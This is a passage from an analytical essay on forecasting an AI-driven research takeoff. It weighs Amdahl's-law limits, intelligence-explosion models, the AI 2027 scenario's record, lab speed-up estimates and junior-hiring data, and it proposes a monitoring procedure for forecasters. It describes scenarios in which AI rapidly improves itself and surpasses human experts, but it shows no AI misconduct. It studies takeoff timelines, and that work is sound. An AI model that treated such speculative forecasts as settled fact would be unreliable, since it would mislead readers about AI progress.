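0.40 × *p* + 0.10 × (1 − *p*).

At the original 30%, this comes to 19%. The fall outside the labs raises it to 22%, and counting both falls, with the discount, raises it to 30%. The outside fall adds less than one percentage point once the forecaster has counted the lab evidence.

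Amdahl's law is one reason to keep the 40% well below certainty. If coding takes 60% of research time and becomes ten times faster, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.40 + 0.60/10) = 2.2.

If coding takes up 60% of research time, faster coding alone can't make research more than 1/0.40 = 2.5 times faster. After a tenfold improvement in coding speed, coding takes up only 13% of the remaining time. Doubling coding speed again would make research 7% faster, whereas doubling the speed of everything else would make it 77% faster.

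The effect on overall AI progress is smaller still, because progress also comes from using more computing power. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, attributes about half of progress to better algorithms. If algorithms improve 2.2 times as fast and computing power grows as before, total progress is about 1.6 times as fast. With infinitely fast coding, total progress would be 1.75 times as fast.

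These limits assume that a lab keeps doing the same mix of work. When code becomes easier to produce, researchers can choose projects that need a lot of code and few chips, so the true gain could be larger. AI may also help with the other 40%. A large acceleration therefore suggests that AI is doing more than coding, which junior hiring data can't show.

### Computing power and research judgement

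A software intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI keeps improving its own software faster and faster, even if the supply of chips stays the same. Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, describes the process as a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. A shortage of computing power weakens the link between labour and effort, because additional researchers, human or artificial, have to share the chips for experiments.

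Much depends on that link. Suppose, for example, that each doubling in the quality of a lab's software doubles the lab's research labour, and that each doubling in quality requires 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. If effort grows in line with labour, each doubling in quality takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes nine and the third takes less than seven.

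Now suppose computing power is fixed and effort grows only with labour to the power 0.55, the weight on labour in the model that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic's acceleration. Doubling labour then multiplies effort by 1.46, which is less than 1.5. Each doubling takes slightly longer than the last, so there is no explosion. A modest difference in how much research depends on chips can therefore determine whether there is an explosion.

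METR's assessment of Anthropic changed Davidson's view of this link only slightly, because it is evidence against only the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers would need ever larger training runs to discover them. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

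Davidson became more optimistic about the other links. Research labour seems to have grown faster than expected for each gain in AI capability. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration needs another explanation, perhaps that research effort produces more progress than people thought, or that the lab added staff and chips unusually quickly.

Tadepalli (2026) is more sceptical in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. In one published model, doubling the growth rate of computing power for experiments would alone make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also distrusts staff reports of very large productivity gains, arguing that a researcher who worked seven times as fast with AI would depend on it so heavily that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing frontier models.

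OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast with frontier AI as with GPT-5.2. This understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 already helped researchers. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 7 is large enough to cast doubt on the self-reports.

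Research judgement may be a separate limit. *AI 2027* distinguishes research engineering (designing and implementing experiments) from "research taste", which includes deciding what to study and which experiments to run. In the scenario, an AI system in January 2027 is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering, but its taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the leading lab. The system still triples the pace of algorithmic progress.

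People who expect a fast takeoff can argue that better research taste also eases the shortage of chips. If a system picks successful experiments twice as often, the same chips yield twice as many successes. Sceptics reply that taste may be slow to acquire, because a bad choice of research direction can take months to show. Tadepalli adds that even an AI that excels at AI research might not soon surpass experts in other fields, where developers may struggle to collect the necessary data.

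Informed people therefore still disagree after seeing much the same evidence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

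A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 50% is odds of 1, so Erdil would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to move from 20% to 50%. Junior hiring outside the labs has a ratio of only about 1.5 for automated engineering in the example above. Its ratio for an explosion is lower because it reveals almost nothing about chips or research taste.

### How the *AI 2027* prediction fared

*AI 2027* predicted that the job market for junior programmers would be "in turmoil" in late 2026 because AI could do everything taught in a computer science degree. It predicted that AI would have taken some jobs and created others, and that people who could manage teams of AIs and check their work would be "making a killing".

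The prediction was right about the direction. The ADP payroll data still showed a large decline in employment among the youngest developers in October. According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, unemployment among new graduates in general reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years.

But this prediction was easy to make in April 2025, when the scenario appeared, because it only required extending a decline in young developers' employment that had lasted more than two years. "Turmoil" also has no threshold, so the prediction can't be scored. It could have been scored if it had specified that young developers' employment in the ADP data would be at least 25% below its late-2022 level by December 2026.

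The claim about people who manage AIs is harder to judge. Senior roles have accounted for most of the recovery in software postings, and AI labs pay very high salaries, but no official statistics separate people who manage agents from other experienced engineers.

The success of the jobs prediction is weak support for the rest of the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, later raised to about 75%. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace. But their estimate of AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date, as a discussion on Second Thoughts points out.

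By November, the AI Futures Project estimated that the boost to research was five months ahead of its scenario. Young developers' employment was far below its 2022 level both when research was well behind the scenario and when it was ahead, so employment would have been a poor guide to how research compared with the scenario.

A fair grade also has to allow for the scenario having been presented as a fast one. Scott Alexander and his co-authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that matches people at nearly everything, but their median dates were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

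In the *AI 2027* scenario, the fictional leading lab is already making algorithmic progress 50% faster with AI in early 2026. The job market for junior engineers worsens in late 2026, after the lab releases a cheaper model, and takeoff follows during 2027. Even in this scenario, junior employment lags automated coding in the lab and gives only months of warning before takeoff.

### What the AI Futures Project's November forecast rests on

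In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

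The forecasters' biggest single source of evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%.

They then used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
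|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point of capability score | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
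| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

None of these methods uses employment statistics. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's data about itself, and an error in either would affect several forecasts at once. Treating the six forecasts as independent would be the same mistake as multiplying the two hiring signals. The forecasters' full model gave later dates when they also required it to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

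The group's earlier updates don't appear to use employment either. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied mainly on METR's time horizons and the progress of coding agents. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up their engineers. The group defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that a leading lab would rather fire its software engineers than stop using it for coding. That choice is hypothetical, so a lab could have an Automated Coder and still keep all its engineers.

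Lab employment enters the November forecast indirectly. Lorica lists staffing data among the material METR reviewed at Anthropic. Here headcount works in the opposite direction from junior hiring. A lab that adds many researchers should make faster progress even without AI, so a forecaster can attribute less of its acceleration to AI. Forecasters should therefore record a lab's total headcount beside its junior share.

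### The Takeoff Tracker

The Takeoff Tracker looks for signs of takeoff in national economic data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses "takeoff" to mean explosive economic growth driven by AI, which could come well after AI begins to speed up its own development. The project builds on the work of the economist William Nordhaus, who in 2021 proposed six tests for whether such growth was near and concluded that it was not.

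The lab tracks twelve US data series, none of which counts jobs, and updates them monthly. For each series, it estimates the trend up to 2019 and simulates the values that would be normal if the series had stayed around its 2010 level. It then compares the latest one-year average with the simulations. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of takeoff, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th as evidence against it.

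| Rating in mid-2026 | Series |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Computing and similar equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total productivity, labour productivity and energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

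The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff, and even the two strong ratings are weak evidence about AI. Both series were rising long before generative AI, and the lab notes that they have continued their historical trends. The method compares them with their 2010 levels, so a series that kept rising at its old pace can get a strong rating.

Some ratings above neutral are also likely by chance. If nothing had changed and the simulations were accurate, each series would have a 15% chance of a mild rating and a 5% chance of a strong one. Twelve series would then produce an average of 1.8 mild ratings and 0.6 strong ones. There were actually three mild ratings and two strong ones, but the series are related, so they can easily rise together.

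A rise in productivity growth would be more convincing evidence of takeoff than a fall in entry-level software employment, but productivity growth has stayed within its usual range. A July 2026 Federal Reserve note found only limited signs of broad transformation in output and employment data, although financial markets had reacted strongly to AI news.

These results are good evidence that AI has not yet transformed the US economy, but much weaker evidence against an approaching takeoff in AI research. A lab with a few thousand employees could double the speed of its research without noticeably changing national productivity. The tracker uses direct measures of economic impact rather than earlier but more speculative signals, so a forecaster should expect it to respond late.

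### A monitoring procedure

A forecaster should keep two estimates, one for the chance that AI does most lab engineering and one for the chance of takeoff by a given date. Data on junior hiring should change the first estimate directly, and the second only through the first. Before looking at new data, the forecaster should write down which hiring patterns would count as evidence, and how likely each would be if AI does most lab engineering and if it doesn't.

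| Series | How often to check | What would raise the first estimate | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers aged 22–25 relative to those aged 35–49, in ADP data | Monthly, comparing six-month averages | A faster fall in the ratio while older developers' employment holds steady | A sustained recovery among the young |
| Junior developer vacancies, with a fixed definition of junior | Quarterly | Fewer junior vacancies, followed by fewer hires | A recovery that also appears in hires |
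| Junior share of technical postings at each AI lab | Save monthly, compare quarterly | A fall at several labs soon after agents improve | A return to the old share while agents keep improving |
| Young developers' share of all developers, in the ACS | Yearly | A fall that confirms the payroll data | No fall outside ADP's clients |

A forecaster using the ADP data needs a baseline rate of decline. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI shrank by 3.8% a year between November 2022 and spring 2026, while in the least exposed it grew by 2.0% a year. The forecaster should calculate the equivalent rate for young developers and change the forecast only when the decline clearly speeds up or stops, because another year at the same rate is not new evidence.

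If employment falls equally among developers of all ages, the cause could be a slump in software or agents that have begun to do senior work too. Output helps to distinguish the two, because firms should produce less software in a slump but as much as before or more if agents are doing the work.

The most informative pattern would be a fall in junior hiring that is concentrated at firms that use agents heavily and comes soon after a major improvement in agents, while interest rates are steady or falling. A forecaster could reasonably give this pattern a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3, but should apply it only once for the whole episode. If those firms resumed hiring juniors while using better agents, the forecaster should lower the estimate.

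The forecaster should give priority to direct evidence whenever it is available. This means reviewing lab disclosures and METR's work every quarter, including capability updates like the one by Kinniment and colleagues. That update covers public models, so it may miss what labs use internally. The important questions for the takeoff estimate are whether AI has begun to choose successful experiments and whether research keeps accelerating after allowing for extra staff and chips. The forecaster needs to check the Takeoff Tracker only once or twice a year, mainly for a break in productivity growth.

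Junior hiring stops being informative when it gets close to zero. If firms stop hiring young programmers completely, employment in the age group keeps falling for about four years as existing staff age out of it. The later falls follow from the original decision and provide no new information about AI. Small numbers make the data noisy even before hiring stops. If a lab usually hires three juniors a quarter, a quarter with only one could easily be chance.

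The signal also stops being useful once senior judgement is the main limit on research. By then agents do nearly all the coding, junior hiring has already responded, and further progress depends on choosing what to try. Counting senior hires instead would not help, because labs might keep hiring senior researchers until AI can replace them. It would be better to track whether staff let AI set research priorities, and whether projects that AI chose succeed as often as those that people chose.

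A forecaster can decide in advance when to stop using junior hiring in the forecast, such as when direct evidence puts the chance that AI does most lab engineering above 95%. At 95%, a further fall in hiring with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise that chance to only 97%, and the illustrative chance of takeoff by about half a percentage point.
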